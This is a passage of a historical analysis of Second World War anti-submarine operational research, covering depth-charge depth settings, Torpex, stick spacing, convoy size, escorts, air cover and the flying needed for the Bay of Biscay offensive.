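The stick of depth charges has a 24 per cent chance of sinking the U-boat. Perfect side-to-side aim would raise this only to 35 per cent, while perfect timing of the release would raise it to 68 per cent.

### From 100 feet to 25

The same geometry shows how much the depth of the explosion matters. The first row below is the 1946 example, and the other rows repeat the calculation for deeper explosions.

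| Depth of explosion (feet) | Average width each charge covers (feet) | Chance that four charges sink the boat |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 24% |
| 40 | 27 | 16% |
| 50 | 13 | 8% |
| 65 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The lethal radius was not a sharp limit, so the true chances at the bottom of the table were probably a little above zero. Baxter mentions a 1944 assessment from photographs that gave a possible lethal radius of 42 feet when two charges exploded on either side of a hull. But those charges held a stronger explosive, and even a 42-foot radius leaves a 100-foot setting useless against a surfaced boat.

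Williams was not the first to make the argument. The Air Ministry quotes him acknowledging that a paper of December 1939 had already pointed out how many U-boats were near the surface when attacked, and how little crews could expect from attacking the rest. Coastal Command's staff also knew that surfaced boats were the best targets, but the charges stayed at their deep settings.

According to Baxter, the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted Williams's report at its first meeting, in the summer of 1941, and changed the setting from 100 to 50 feet as a first step. Lancaster University says the change was complete by the end of the year, but fuze errors meant charges could explode at about 65 feet. Based on the figures in the table, that was still too deep for nearly all the boats Williams wanted to attack.

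A 25-foot setting needed a new pistol, the device that detonates a charge at a chosen water pressure. According to the Air Ministry, this pistol was not available until July 1942. Walton attributes the delay more to the time it took to convince the Air Staff with evidence. The need for persuasion may explain why nothing happened between 1939 and 1941, but the lack of a suitable pistol seems to have been the main obstacle after the committee accepted the report.

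Blackett later wrote that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive, when in fact "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster". The change was harder than this suggests, because for most of the period the adjuster had no 25-foot mark. The prisoners were partly right, because a new explosive had come into use at about the same time.

### Why American bombs did worse

American aircraft commonly used a 50-foot setting when the United States entered the war, and most had changed to 25 feet by the second half of 1942. But tests showed that American bombs set to 25 feet in early 1943 fired at depths from 27 to 64 feet, with an average of about 40. British charges fired very close to the right depth.

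*Attacks by Aircraft* compares the results of both with the theoretical predictions. The predicted figures are higher than the 24 per cent in the example because they cover attacks from all angles and more effective bombs.

| Bombs in the stick | British, expected | British, actual | American, expected | American, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5% | 20% | 23.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 34% | 28% | 41.5% | 27% |
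| 6 | 51% | 37% | 54% | 33% |
| 8 | 57% | 55% | 66% | 36% |

On average, British crews achieved 87 per cent of what theory predicted and American crews 57 per cent, about a third less. The earlier table predicts almost exactly the same reduction for charges that explode at 40 feet instead of 30.

The match may be partly luck. The British figures cover daylight attacks on visible boats, while the American ones include attacks on submerged boats. To compensate, the American figures count serious damage as success, which is too generous according to the chapter. The true American shortfall was therefore probably larger, and poorer aim may account for some of it.

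### Did lethality rise fivefold at once?

In HistoryNet's popular version of the story, American scientists had the setting changed from 75 feet to 25, and the lethality of air attacks "instantly" rose fivefold. In this version, the Germans credited the Americans with a new explosive, much as the prisoners in Blackett's account credited the British.

The American records contain one direct comparison. In the second half of 1942, 39 attacks still used the 50-foot setting, and 3 per cent of them sank or damaged the U-boat. The rate for all 167 attacks was 11 per cent. (The online transcription of the table prints 5 per cent as the total, but the chapter's text gives 11, and the separate rows agree with the text.)

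The 167 attacks include the 39 with the deeper setting. The other 128 had a success rate of about 14 per cent, roughly five times as high. But only one of the 39 attacks succeeded, and a second success would have reduced the ratio to less than three to one. If the setting made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in thirty. Crews still using the old setting may also have been behind in other ways.

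The British figures rose more slowly. Lancaster University says 7 per cent of attacks in the second half of 1942 sank the U-boat. That is twice Williams's 1941 figure if his probable sinkings are counted, and seven times his figure if only definite ones are. The probable sinkings of that period are doubtful. Seven of the assessors' verdicts from July 1940 to March 1941 remain unconfirmed, and Baxter writes that Coastal Command is credited with only one U-boat before 1942.

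A fivefold rise is therefore possible, but it took more than a year and had other causes besides the depth setting. It also fell short of Williams's prediction that the new setting and closer spacing of the charges would together sink 10 to 20 per cent of the boats attacked.

### Torpex

The new explosive, Torpex, replaced amatol, a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate. Torpex combined TNT and aluminium powder with RDX, a much more powerful explosive that Britain could make only in small quantities. According to Baxter, Torpex was about 50 per cent more powerful underwater.

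In September 1941 Sir Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, asked the Air Ministry for the explosive RDX. The ministry offered him the weaker Minol because Bomber Command wanted the RDX for its bombs. The Admiralty could spare enough to fill about 260 aircraft charges a month, roughly what Coastal Command used. Blackett urged Joubert to keep asking for some of the supply intended for the Air Ministry's "big and beautiful bombs".

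Torpex charges became available in April 1942, and by June Coastal Command was receiving about 150 a week. The 25-foot pistol followed in July. Because the two changes came so close together, the Command's overall results cannot separate their effects. Comparing squadrons would not separate them either, since the first Torpex charges went to the squadrons with the best attack records. Joubert thought the new setting had probably helped at least as much as the explosive.

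The American calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of Torpex alone. Torpex raised the lethal radius of the 350-pound American bomb from 17½ to 22 feet, which widens each bomb's strip from about 40 feet to about 50. With four bombs spaced to match, the chance would rise by a quarter, from 24 per cent to about 30.

The ORS had hoped for more. By the Air Ministry's account, it reckoned that lethality would grow with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would raise lethality by about 75 per cent. Lancaster University attributes the cube rule to the Admiralty and says the ORS disputed the Admiralty's view of how quickly an explosion weakens with distance. The cube rule would suit a boat that might be at any depth. If the boat is known to be near the surface and the charges explode there, a larger lethal radius mostly adds horizontal coverage.

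Torpex could not have replaced the shallow setting. A charge set to 100 feet exploded 86 feet below a surfaced boat, and no likely improvement in explosives would have extended the lethal range that far.

### Spacing, practice and bombsights

Williams had wanted the charges closer together. By 1942 Coastal Command was spacing them 36 feet apart, so that their lethal areas just overlapped. In early 1943 the ORS reversed this advice. It calculated from the errors measured in photographs that a spacing of 100 feet would raise sinkings from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks, and the Command adopted the wider spacing in March.

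The American example shows why leaving gaps could help. With the errors that *Attacks by Aircraft* assumes, four bombs have these chances:

| Spacing | Attack from the side | Attack along the U-boat's track |
|---|---|---|
| 36 feet | 22% | 27% |
| 100 feet | 20% | 39% |

In an attack along the U-boat's track, each bomb's lethal area is 190 feet long in the direction of flight, so bombs 36 feet apart mostly cover the same water. Wider spacing lengthens the stick without leaving gaps, except in an attack from the side, where the loss is small. American analysts recommended about 75 feet for all angles of attack because adjusting the spacing each time would have caused delay.

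The American results for different numbers of bombs had shown that longer sticks also helped. A crew that dropped everything at once had nothing left for a second U-boat, but a second chance was rare. *Attacks by Aircraft* calculates that a crew was justified in dropping as many as ten 350-pound bombs on the first boat unless the chance of another Class A attack was at least 25 per cent. Coastal Command was more cautious. In June 1943 it instructed crews on patrol to drop up to six charges at a time and crews escorting convoys to drop four, according to a copy of the instruction that k9kiwi posted on an aviation forum. The instruction also discouraged attacks on boats that would have been submerged for more than 30 seconds when the charges exploded.

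Practice could greatly reduce aiming errors, at least in training. In one American squadron, each pilot made about 100 practice attacks on a towed target over three weeks. The average overshoot fell from 135 feet to 18. Half the bombs had fallen within 98 feet of the average point before the practice, and half fell within 40 feet of it afterward. These improvements would have raised the four-bomb stick's chance of success from about 26 per cent to 79. Errors in real attacks were considerably larger.

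Bombsights were slower to arrive. The ORS put much effort into one low-level sight that failed. It worked only from one height, and a small error in that height spoiled the aim. The successful Mark III measured how fast the angle to the target was changing, which made it less sensitive to errors in height and speed. The ORS was rather pessimistic about the Mark III when it first saw it in 1941, and it came into use in mid-1943. The Air Ministry says crews sank more U-boats by eye than with any bombsight.

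### The dispute over bigger and smaller bombs

Joubert did not accept that aiming was the main problem. In early 1942 he asked for a much larger weapon, which became a 600-pound bomb. By August he was complaining to the Admiralty that the 250-pound Torpex charge disappointed him more and more. He had hoped it would sink at least 20 per cent of the boats attacked, but it was sinking about 6 per cent.

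Joubert had some reason to distrust small weapons. In December 1939 a Coastal Command aircraft hit the British submarine *Snapper* at the base of its conning tower with a 100-pound bomb, breaking only four light bulbs. He had also heard that another British submarine, *Talisman*, had carried on undisturbed after an aircraft attacked it quite accurately with the new charges. The Admiralty replied that *Talisman* had been 47 feet down and needed at least 14 days of repairs.

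The disagreement was about how accurately crews aimed. They reported errors of about 20 yards along the aircraft's course and 10 yards to the side, and the Air Staff accepted these figures. The ORS thought the errors were much larger, and photographs later showed about 50 to 60 yards along the course and roughly half that to the side.

Joubert concluded from his crews' reports that the charges were far weaker than the scientists claimed, but the crews were wrong about their aim. With the accuracy they reported, the four charges in the American example should have sunk about 70 per cent of the boats near the surface. Assuming that two attacks in five were on such boats, that would be about 28 per cent of all attacks, whereas Coastal Command was sinking 6 or 7 per cent. With the aiming errors shown in the photographs, the same calculation gives about 19 per cent of boats near the surface, or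 8 per cent of all attacks, which is close to the actual result.

The 600-pound bomb had a lethal radius of 28 feet, compared with 19 for the depth charge. But it weighed as much as 2.4 depth charges, which could cover a strip about 91 feet wide, while the single bomb could cover only 56 feet. The ORS preferred many smaller explosions because of the size of the aiming errors. American calculations also showed that 350-pound bombs were better than 650-pound bombs for the same total weight.

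Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, promoted a 35-pound bomb that exploded only on contact, but Baxter says the statistics did not support his proposal. An aircraft could carry seven of these bombs for the weight of one depth charge, but carrying many small bombs required more racks, and a bomb that missed did no damage. American calculations suggested that contact bombs of the hedgehog type could do better than TNT-filled depth bombs for loads under about 1,000 pounds. But flat-nosed 350-pound depth bombs filled with Torpex did better than contact bombs at every load.

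One advantage of the 600-pound bomb was that crews could drop it from up to 5,000 feet, whereas the depth charge had a limit of 500. This mattered in the summer of 1943, when U-boats stayed on the surface to fight and shot down many aircraft. Sir John Slessor, who had replaced Joubert, kept his crews attacking at low level.

By the end of the war, Coastal Command had dropped 5,790 Torpex depth charges in 1,170 attacks, and 97 of the 600-pound bombs in 28 attacks. The bomb sank one U-boat in 1943. Waddington thought developing it had almost certainly been a mistake. Twenty-eight attacks are too few to judge how lethal it was, but the depth charge's later record showed that Coastal Command had not needed a bigger weapon.

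### Lethality from 1941 to 1945

The usual account is that lethality rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1944. The figures do not all count the same attacks:

| Period | Share of attacks that sank the U-boat | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to May 1941 | 1%, or 3½% with probable sinkings | All |
| Summer 1942 | 6% | Apparently all |
| Second half of 1942 | 7% | All |
| July–October 1943 | 30% | Visible U-boats |
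| 1944 | About 40% | Visible U-boats |
| Last months of the war | Up to 60% | The few U-boats seen on the surface |

The Air Ministry gives the 2 or 3 per cent as the lethality of attacks on visible U-boats, but the figure is so close to Williams's for all attacks that it may come from the same count. If Class A attacks still made up two in five of the total and the others sank nothing, the 7 per cent for late 1942 would mean that about 17 per cent of Class A attacks were lethal. On that basis, lethality rose by a factor of almost two and a half between late 1942 and 1944.

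The later changes in aiming could account for all of that. The estimated gains were 50 per cent from correcting the aiming point and about 35 per cent each from the wider spacing and the Mark III sight. Multiplied together, they would raise 17 per cent to 46 per cent. The gains overlap, and many aircraft never had the sight, so the actual figure was, unsurprisingly, a little lower.

The U-boats' own behaviour also raised the success rate. *Attacks by Aircraft* breaks down American attacks by what the boat was doing:

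| State of the U-boat | July–Dec 1942: attacks | Sunk or damaged | Jan–July 1943: attacks | Sunk or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 49 | 33% | 84 | 31% |
| Submerged up to 15 seconds | 38 | 3% | 11 | 18% |
| Submerged longer | 59 | 2% | 20 | 0% |
| Other | 9 | 8% | 33 | 30% |
| All, as printed or given in the text | 167 | 11% | 150 | 25% |

The rows add up to slightly fewer attacks than the totals, probably because of copying errors, but the pattern is clear. The overall success rate more than doubled, while the rate against visible boats hardly changed. Crews did better mainly because more of the boats they attacked were visible. One reason for this was the emphasis on prompt, surprise attacks. Another was that from April 1943 U-boats were staying on the surface to fight.

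Even the first 15 seconds under water made a large difference. In the second half of 1942, only one of the 38 attacks on boats that had just submerged succeeded, although these counted as Class A. British analysts also found such attacks much less lethal than attacks on visible boats. In a small sample of photographs, the average error along the aircraft's course was 192 feet for boats that had just submerged, compared with 141 feet for visible ones.

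## Convoy size and the value of escorts

Few convoys could wait for Coastal Command to sink the U-boats in their path. Their losses also depended on how many merchant ships sailed together, how many warships escorted them and how long aircraft stayed overhead.

In 1942 the Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It preferred about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60. Its rule of thumb for escorts was three warships plus one for every ten merchant ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, which quotes Blackett's account, nobody seemed to know where this rule came from.

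Blackett saw that the Admiralty's rule for assigning escorts contradicted its preference for small convoys. The rule gave five escorts to a convoy of 20 ships and nine to a convoy of 60, which was supposed to make them equally safe. Combining three convoys of 20 would give 60 ships 15 escorts, six more than the rule required, so by that rule the Admiralty should have preferred the combined convoy.

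Blackett's group at the Admiralty had begun by measuring how much escorts and aircraft reduced losses, according to McCue, in *Blackett's War*, a review of Budiansky's book. After the heavy losses of autumn 1942, they looked for a quick improvement that did not depend on getting more aircraft. They compared the losses of large and small convoys over the previous two years:

| Convoy size | Average number of ships | Share of ships lost | Ships lost per convoy |
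|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 ships | 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Over 40 ships | 54 | 1.1% | 0.6 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. If every convoy loses about the same number of ships, sailing half as many convoys of twice the size halves the total lost. The naval history site Naval Gazing points out that the number of ships lost in each attack would not, on its own, have shown any advantage in size.

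Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist larger convoys, so his group spent several weeks collecting more evidence, some of it from captured U-boat crews. He also asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children to cross the Atlantic in. After "some weeks of earnest argument" the Admiralty changed its orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

### Why larger convoys lost a smaller share

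To sink a particular merchant ship, a U-boat had to find the convoy, get through the escorts, and hit that ship instead of another. Blackett's group found that U-boats sighted large convoys about as often as small ones. A U-boat that got through the escorts sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts for each mile of the convoy's perimeter. Merchant ships fill an area and escorts guard its edge, which grows more slowly than the area. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of one convoy that replaces four smaller ones and takes over all their escorts. It covers four times the area of each smaller convoy but has only twice the perimeter, so the escorts are twice as close together.

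In practice the perimeter grew even more slowly, because escorts kept some distance from the merchant ships. Suppose the columns are 1,000 yards apart, the ships within each column are 800 yards apart, and the escorts stay three miles outside the convoy:

| Merchant ships | Formation | Perimeter (miles) | Escorts needed for one every five miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 columns of 4 | 25 | 5 |
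| 40 | 10 columns of 4 | 30 | 6 |
| 80 | 16 columns of 5 | 37 | 7 or 8 |

Four convoys of 20 ships would need 20 escorts, while one convoy of 80 would need seven or eight. McCue writes that another analyst supplied the perimeter argument only after Blackett had found the pattern in the records.

### How often U-boats found convoys

The American analysts Sternhell and Thorndike worked out in more detail how convoys reduced contacts. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of their 1946 report, first estimates how much farther away a U-boat could see a convoy than a single ship. Most of the difference came from smoke. In their example, a U-boat can see a ship at 4 miles and its smoke at 24, and each ship makes smoke a tenth of the time.

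| Ships in convoy | Average sighting range (miles) | 6 miles × cube root of the number of ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 64 | 23 | 24 |

The middle figure is doubtful, since eight ships that smoke independently of one another should be visible at an average of about 15 miles.

Sight mattered more than radar or sonar for finding ships. Near the end of the war, American submarines made about 800 contacts by sight, 300 by radar and 50 by sonar. Their radar detected groups of three or four ships only about 35 per cent farther away than single ships. Sonar might detect a 50-ship convoy at three times the range of a single ship, but only in good conditions. Sternhell and Thorndike therefore treat the overall detection range as roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of ships.

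If ships sail in convoys of n, there are only 1/n as many targets to find, and U-boats can detect each from n^(1/3) times as far away. Compared with the same ships sailing alone, the number of contacts falls to:

**n^(1/3) × 1/n = n^(−2/3)**

U-boats meet ships in convoys of 64 one sixteenth as often as they would meet the same ships sailing alone, and ships in convoys of 30 about one tenth as often. The Admiralty could also steer a few convoys around known U-boats more easily than hundreds of separate ships.

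The formula differs slightly from Blackett's finding. It implies that U-boats would sight a convoy of 54 ships about 19 per cent more often than one of 32. This increase is small compared with the gain from having fewer convoys.

### The tenfold gain and the wolf packs

To estimate the overall gain, Sternhell and Thorndike also consider what happened after a contact. They estimate that aircraft should stop at least half the approaching U-boats, and warships at least half of the rest, which would leave less than a quarter. But a convoy was large and slow to turn, which made the approach easier, so they assume that half would get through.

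A U-boat that did get into position was likely to sink more ships. A torpedo fired from the side crossed several columns. If the ships were 140 yards long and 800 yards apart in each column, it had a 17½ per cent chance of hitting a ship in any one column, and about 44 per cent over three. Four torpedoes would score an average of about 1.8 hits and sink 1 to 1½ ships. A salvo at a lone ship would sink an average of ½ to 1, so the convoy lost about twice as many. For 30-ship convoys, the total losses relative to the same ships sailing alone are:

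**1/10 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/10**

In early 1942, in the waters the US Navy was responsible for, the monthly loss rate was 4 per cent for ships in convoy and 20 per cent for ships sailing alone. Sailing in convoy therefore gave a fivefold advantage instead of a tenfold one.

Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that wolf packs account for the difference. If every U-boat that found a convoy brought in nine others, and all ten attacked effectively, the tenfold advantage would disappear. A fivefold gain would mean that each contact brought in one extra U-boat on average. That average is plausible, because many convoys met only one boat, and usually only part of a pack was attacking at any moment. Each American submarine in a group of about three made 1.7 times as many contacts as a submarine hunting alone.

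The estimate is too rough for this agreement to prove much, because the factors of a half and two are largely judgement. Many ships sailing alone in early 1942 were off the American coast, where the U-boats had gathered, so the comparison may partly reflect where the ships were.

### Losses from 114 convoys

Sternhell and Thorndike also studied the effect of convoy size directly, using 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Each crossing took about a week.

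| Merchant ships | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The last column uses the middle of each size range. Convoys lost about one ship each whatever their size, so a ship in the largest group was roughly a third as likely to be lost as a ship in the smallest.

The largest convoys had almost the same number of escorts as the smallest, spread around a longer perimeter. U-boats should have got through more often by the perimeter argument, but losses hardly rose. Either the perimeter did not grow enough to matter, or the sample was too small to show the effect.

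Another set of figures covers 42 wolf-pack attacks in 1941 and 1942. In attacks on convoys of 15 or more ships, U-boats sank an average of 0.7 to 1.2 ships each, with no clear tendency to sink more from larger convoys. The online copy misprints the average size of convoys with 45 to 54 ships as 78.3, but this doesn't affect the figures for sinkings per U-boat.

The number of ships sunk did rise with size among smaller convoys, where a submarine could run short of targets. American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships when the target was a lone Japanese ship, 0.71 from convoys of five, and about 1.1 from convoys of 15 to 20. The share of ships lost still fell, from 23 per cent for lone ships to about 6 or 7 per cent in the largest of these convoys.

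Losses were unevenly distributed, so the averages for the 114 convoys are less exact than they look. *Convoys*, a set of wartime tables, lists 14 North Atlantic convoys that arrived in January 1943, which averaged 33 merchant ships and 6.9 escorts. U-boats sank 15 ships in these convoys, 14 of them in four slow westbound convoys.

If the 114 convoys were divided equally among the three sizes, each average would rest on only about 18 days with sinkings. Chance could easily shift such an average by a third. A threefold rise in losses from the smallest to the largest convoys would probably have shown up, but a 50 percent rise might not have.

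The table also excludes stragglers, the ships that fell behind their convoys. Sternhell and Thorndike give 160 sinkings in all, but one per convoy accounts for only about 110, so the other 50 were presumably stragglers. If the convoys averaged 40 ships, U-boats sank about 1.1 per cent of all ships as stragglers. If ships straggled equally often in convoys of every size, total losses would be about 5.6 per cent for the smallest convoys and 2.8 per cent for the largest, a ratio of two to one that is close to Blackett's result.

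### The value of each escort

Since size made little difference to what a U-boat sank, Sternhell and Thorndike looked at how much escorts did. These figures are for wolf-pack attacks in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942:

| Average number of escorts | Pack attacks | Ships sunk per U-boat in the pack | 1.2 − 0.075 × escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 6.7 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
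| 11.1 | 75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

On the assumption that a U-boat would sink 1.2 ships from an unescorted convoy, and that each escort reduces this by about 0.075, six U-boats would sink 4½ ships from a convoy with six escorts and just over three from a convoy with nine.

Sixteen escorts would reduce losses to zero on this formula, but Sternhell and Thorndike doubt that any number could give complete protection. They suggest that U-boat commanders may have become unwilling to press attacks against strong escorts. They also infer from the length of the perimeter that each escort guarded about two miles of it, and so could detect a surfaced U-boat at night only within about a mile.

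The figure of 0.075 could be too low because the table omits attacks that the escorts prevented. It could also be too high if escort groups grew larger during the two years while radar spread through the fleet, because some of the improvement would then have come from radar. The table includes 148 pack attacks, but the table by convoy size includes only 42 for the same years, so the two tables probably define an attack differently.

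By 1943, better-equipped escorts could achieve much more. In early May, as many as 55 U-boats deployed against Convoy ONS 5, which had left Liverpool with 42 ships, and about 15 were in contact on the evening of 5 May. When fog came down, the escorts could still find the U-boats with radar that the boats' search receivers could not detect. Weapons and Warfare reports about 24 U-boat attacks that night, and the loss of 12 merchant ships and seven U-boats over the whole battle. The escorts were also well trained, partly through the war games of the Western Approaches Tactical Unit.

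### Aircraft over the convoy

To measure how much aircraft helped by forcing U-boats to dive, Sternhell and Thorndike compared days with and without air cover for North Atlantic convoys that U-boats had already found, between August and December 1942:

| | Days | Ships torpedoed | Ships torpedoed per day | Average U-boats in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With air cover | 38 | 23 | 0.60 | 4.9 |
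| Without air cover | 43 | 75 | 1.75 | 5.5 |

On days with air cover, an average of four aircraft each spent about two hours with the convoy. Losses were about a third of those on other days, or about two fifths after adjusting for the smaller U-boat packs on covered days. Weapons and Warfare says eight hours of cover a day reduced losses *by* a third, which is probably a slip for *to* a third.

The comparison between days with and without air cover is fairly good because it covers the same convoys in the same months. But the days without air cover were presumably often in mid-ocean, where the U-boats had more time to gather and attack. Bad weather could also keep aircraft away, though it would make attacks harder too. These differences might change the size of the effect, but they probably don't explain all of the threefold gap. Extending air cover to mid-ocean required more long-range aircraft.

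Sternhell and Thorndike think air cover also made a convoy's speed more valuable, because U-boats that had to dive could not keep up with a fast convoy. They compare losses from August 1942 to January 1943:

| | 7-knot convoys | 9½-knot convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Westbound | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Speed seems to have helped eastbound convoys much more than westbound ones. Eastbound convoys sailed farther north, where aircraft from Iceland could reach them, and aircraft attacked 40 U-boats around them but only five around westbound convoys. Better air cover could explain why speed helped more, except that slow eastbound convoys lost more ships than slow westbound ones despite having it. When Sternhell and Thorndike compared only convoys on northerly routes, fast convoys lost an average of 1.3 ships and slow ones 1.9.

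### Combining the effects

Sternhell and Thorndike use these results to compare convoys of three sizes. They assume that ten merchant ships and one escort are ready to sail every day, and that aircraft can spend 12 hours a day with convoys. Larger convoys therefore sail less often, but each has more escorts and more air cover.

| Ships in convoy | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts | 3 | 6 | 9 |
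| Hours of air cover a day | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Relative losses due to size | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Relative losses due to escorts | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Relative losses due to air cover | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All three together | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

A ship in the 90-ship convoy faces about a tenth of the risk of a ship in the 30-ship convoy. But this estimate assumes that commanders pool all the escorts and aircraft, and Sternhell and Thorndike admit that they based their air cover curves on very qualitative arguments. The recorded gain was smaller, with Blackett's larger convoys losing ships at a little under half the rate of his smaller ones.

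### Whether larger convoys could have come earlier

McCue writes that losses fell dramatically after the Admiralty accepted Blackett's advice. But the reinforcements of warships and aircraft reached the North Atlantic in the same months, so the fall in losses cannot show how much the larger convoys contributed. According to *Numbers are Essential*, some of the warships became available because the Allies suspended the Arctic convoys to Russia. The best evidence for larger convoys remains the comparison of large and small convoys that sailed before the change.

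The Admiralty could have made that comparison earlier, since Blackett used records from the previous two years. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes an older mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, a civilian engineer serving in the naval reserve. The Admiralty printed the analysis early in 1918, but nobody acted on it.

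The American figures give a rough estimate of the losses caused by the delay. Between August 1942 and January 1943, 94 transatlantic convoys carried 3,647 ships and lost 117. Convoys of 60 would have carried the same ships in about 61 crossings. At the same loss per convoy, U-boats would have sunk about 76 ships, or about 88 if they sighted the larger convoys more often, as the cube-root formula predicts. That would have saved 30 or 40 ships in six months, not counting any benefit from the escorts the change would have freed.

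Dönitz might have reduced this saving by sending a larger pack against each convoy, since there would have been fewer to attack. The comparison is between large and small convoys that sailed in the same period, so it can't show what would have happened if every convoy had been large.

### Firing at the whole convoy

Blackett's argument also depended on U-boats slipping past the escorts and aiming at individual ships. In September 1940 the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff considered another method, in which a U-boat stayed about 8,000 yards from the centre of a 45-ship convoy and fired into the mass of ships. They estimated that 70 to 95 per cent of the torpedoes would hit, according to Lloyd and colleagues.

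Lloyd and colleagues ran a computer simulation of a simultaneous torpedo attack on Convoy SC 107, which had 42 merchant ships. In the real battle in November 1942, 14 U-boats sank 15 ships over four days, or 1.1 per U-boat. In the simulation, 16 U-boats fired 64 torpedoes at once and sank an average of 29 ships, or 1.8 per U-boat. They assume that the escorts would not have noticed the U-boats before the attack, because few escorts had radar that could detect a U-boat at the distance from which it fired.

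A convoy four times as large looks twice as dense from the side, so a torpedo fired into it is twice as likely to hit. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that its ships would be twice as vulnerable, which is true if four times as many U-boats attack it. If the same number attacked, they would hit twice as many ships, but each ship's risk would still halve because the convoy has four times as many ships. Large convoys would have lost much of their advantage, but probably not all of it. The Germans never adopted this method of attack.

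### The cost of waiting

Ships in convoy carried less cargo over time than ships sailing independently, because they waited in port for the convoy to form and fast ships had to sail at the speed of slow ones. Larger convoys sailed less often, so ships waited longer, and many arrived at once and had to queue to unload.

Sternhell and Thorndike give the example of a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships. If 90-ship convoys increase the time in port to 20 days, each trip takes 30 days instead of 25, and the ship carries a sixth less cargo a month. (They give the loss as 20 per cent, which is the increase in trip time.) The effect on cargo is like losing a sixth of the fleet immediately, so larger convoys are worthwhile only if they save a comparable number of ships.

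Large convoys were also harder to control. They kept radio silence, so the commodore, the officer in charge of the merchant ships, had to pass signals visually from ship to ship. Sternhell and Thorndike do not think straggling was much worse in large convoys, because ships usually fell behind through engine trouble. However, an official naval despatch in The Gazette argues that in the midwinter darkness of the Arctic, a convoy small enough to keep together had an excellent chance of crossing unseen, whereas a large one would probably scatter.

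In some circumstances it was better not to convoy. Sternhell and Thorndike analysed American coastal convoys in June 1943, which were fairly small and sailed about every five days. The ships spent 43 per cent of their time in port, nearly half of it waiting for convoys to form. Sailing alone at their own speed would also have saved 19 per cent of their time at sea. Without convoys, they could have carried the same cargo in 69 per cent of the time, or about 45 per cent more cargo a month.

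But without convoys the Allies would also have lost more ships. Sternhell and Thorndike assume monthly losses of 4 per cent for ships at sea in convoy and 20 per cent for ships at sea alone. The table applies these rates to two fleets that start at the same size and get no new ships. Cargo is measured relative to what the convoyed fleet carries in a month at its original size.

| Months | Ships left, in convoy | Ships left, alone | Total cargo, in convoy | Total cargo, alone |
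|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 65% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 87% | 42% | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 85% | 37% | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 76% | 18% | 10.5 | 8.3 |

After about three months the convoyed fleet carries more cargo each month than ships sailing alone, but its total takes nearly seven months to catch up. Sailing alone would therefore deliver more cargo in a war that was sure to end within six months, though more seamen would drown. A steady supply of new ships would lengthen the time needed to catch up, as would a lower loss rate for ships sailing alone.

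Nobody could know how long the war would last. Sternhell and Thorndike favour convoys in cases of doubt, because sailing ships alone in a long war would do more harm than convoying them unnecessarily in a short one.

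## The Bay of Biscay air offensive

Air cover over a convoy could only stop U-boats that had already found it, but aircraft could also attack U-boats on their way to and from their patrol areas. Almost every boat based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to and from the Atlantic, within reach of aircraft flying from Britain. The boats crossed the Bay through a band of sea about 300 miles wide, whereas in the open ocean a few dozen of them were spread over millions of square miles.

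British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay from September 1941 (McCue, 1990). The patrols were meant to form an "unclimbable fence", a band of searched water so wide that every U-boat had to surface while crossing it. McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* reconstructs the campaign month by month from Allied flying records and Dönitz's war diary.

### The flying needed to sight every crossing

Late in 1942, analysts worked out how much flying a successful offensive would need. Sternhell and Thorndike set out the argument in *Offensive Search*. It starts with the time a U-boat spent on the surface while crossing the 300-mile band:

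| Share of time on the surface | Surface speed (knots) | Hours to cross | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 42 | 21 |
| 20% | 10 | 71 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 125 | 13 |

A U-boat that stayed submerged as much as possible took more than five days to cross the bay and still spent about 13 hours on the surface. One that crossed at 17 knots took less than a day and spent only five more hours on the surface.

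Suppose r boats cross in a month, which has about 720 hours. If each is on the surface for 13 hours, an average of r × 13/720 boats are on the surface at any moment. Aircraft that fly h hours with a sweep rate of Q (the area searched in an hour) over an area A should then make this many sightings:

**sightings = Q × h × (r × 13/720) / A**

For the aircraft to make as many sightings as there are crossings, the left side must equal r. The r then cancels:

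**h = 720 × A / (Q × 13)**

The area was about 300 miles square, or 90,000 square miles. With metre-wave radar, which had a sweep rate of about 800 square miles an hour, the formula gives roughly 6,000 flying hours a month. With centimetre radar, at 2,800 square miles an hour, it gives 1,800. A long-range aircraft could fly about 50 hours a month, so the offensive needed about 120 aircraft with the older radar or 40 with the newer.

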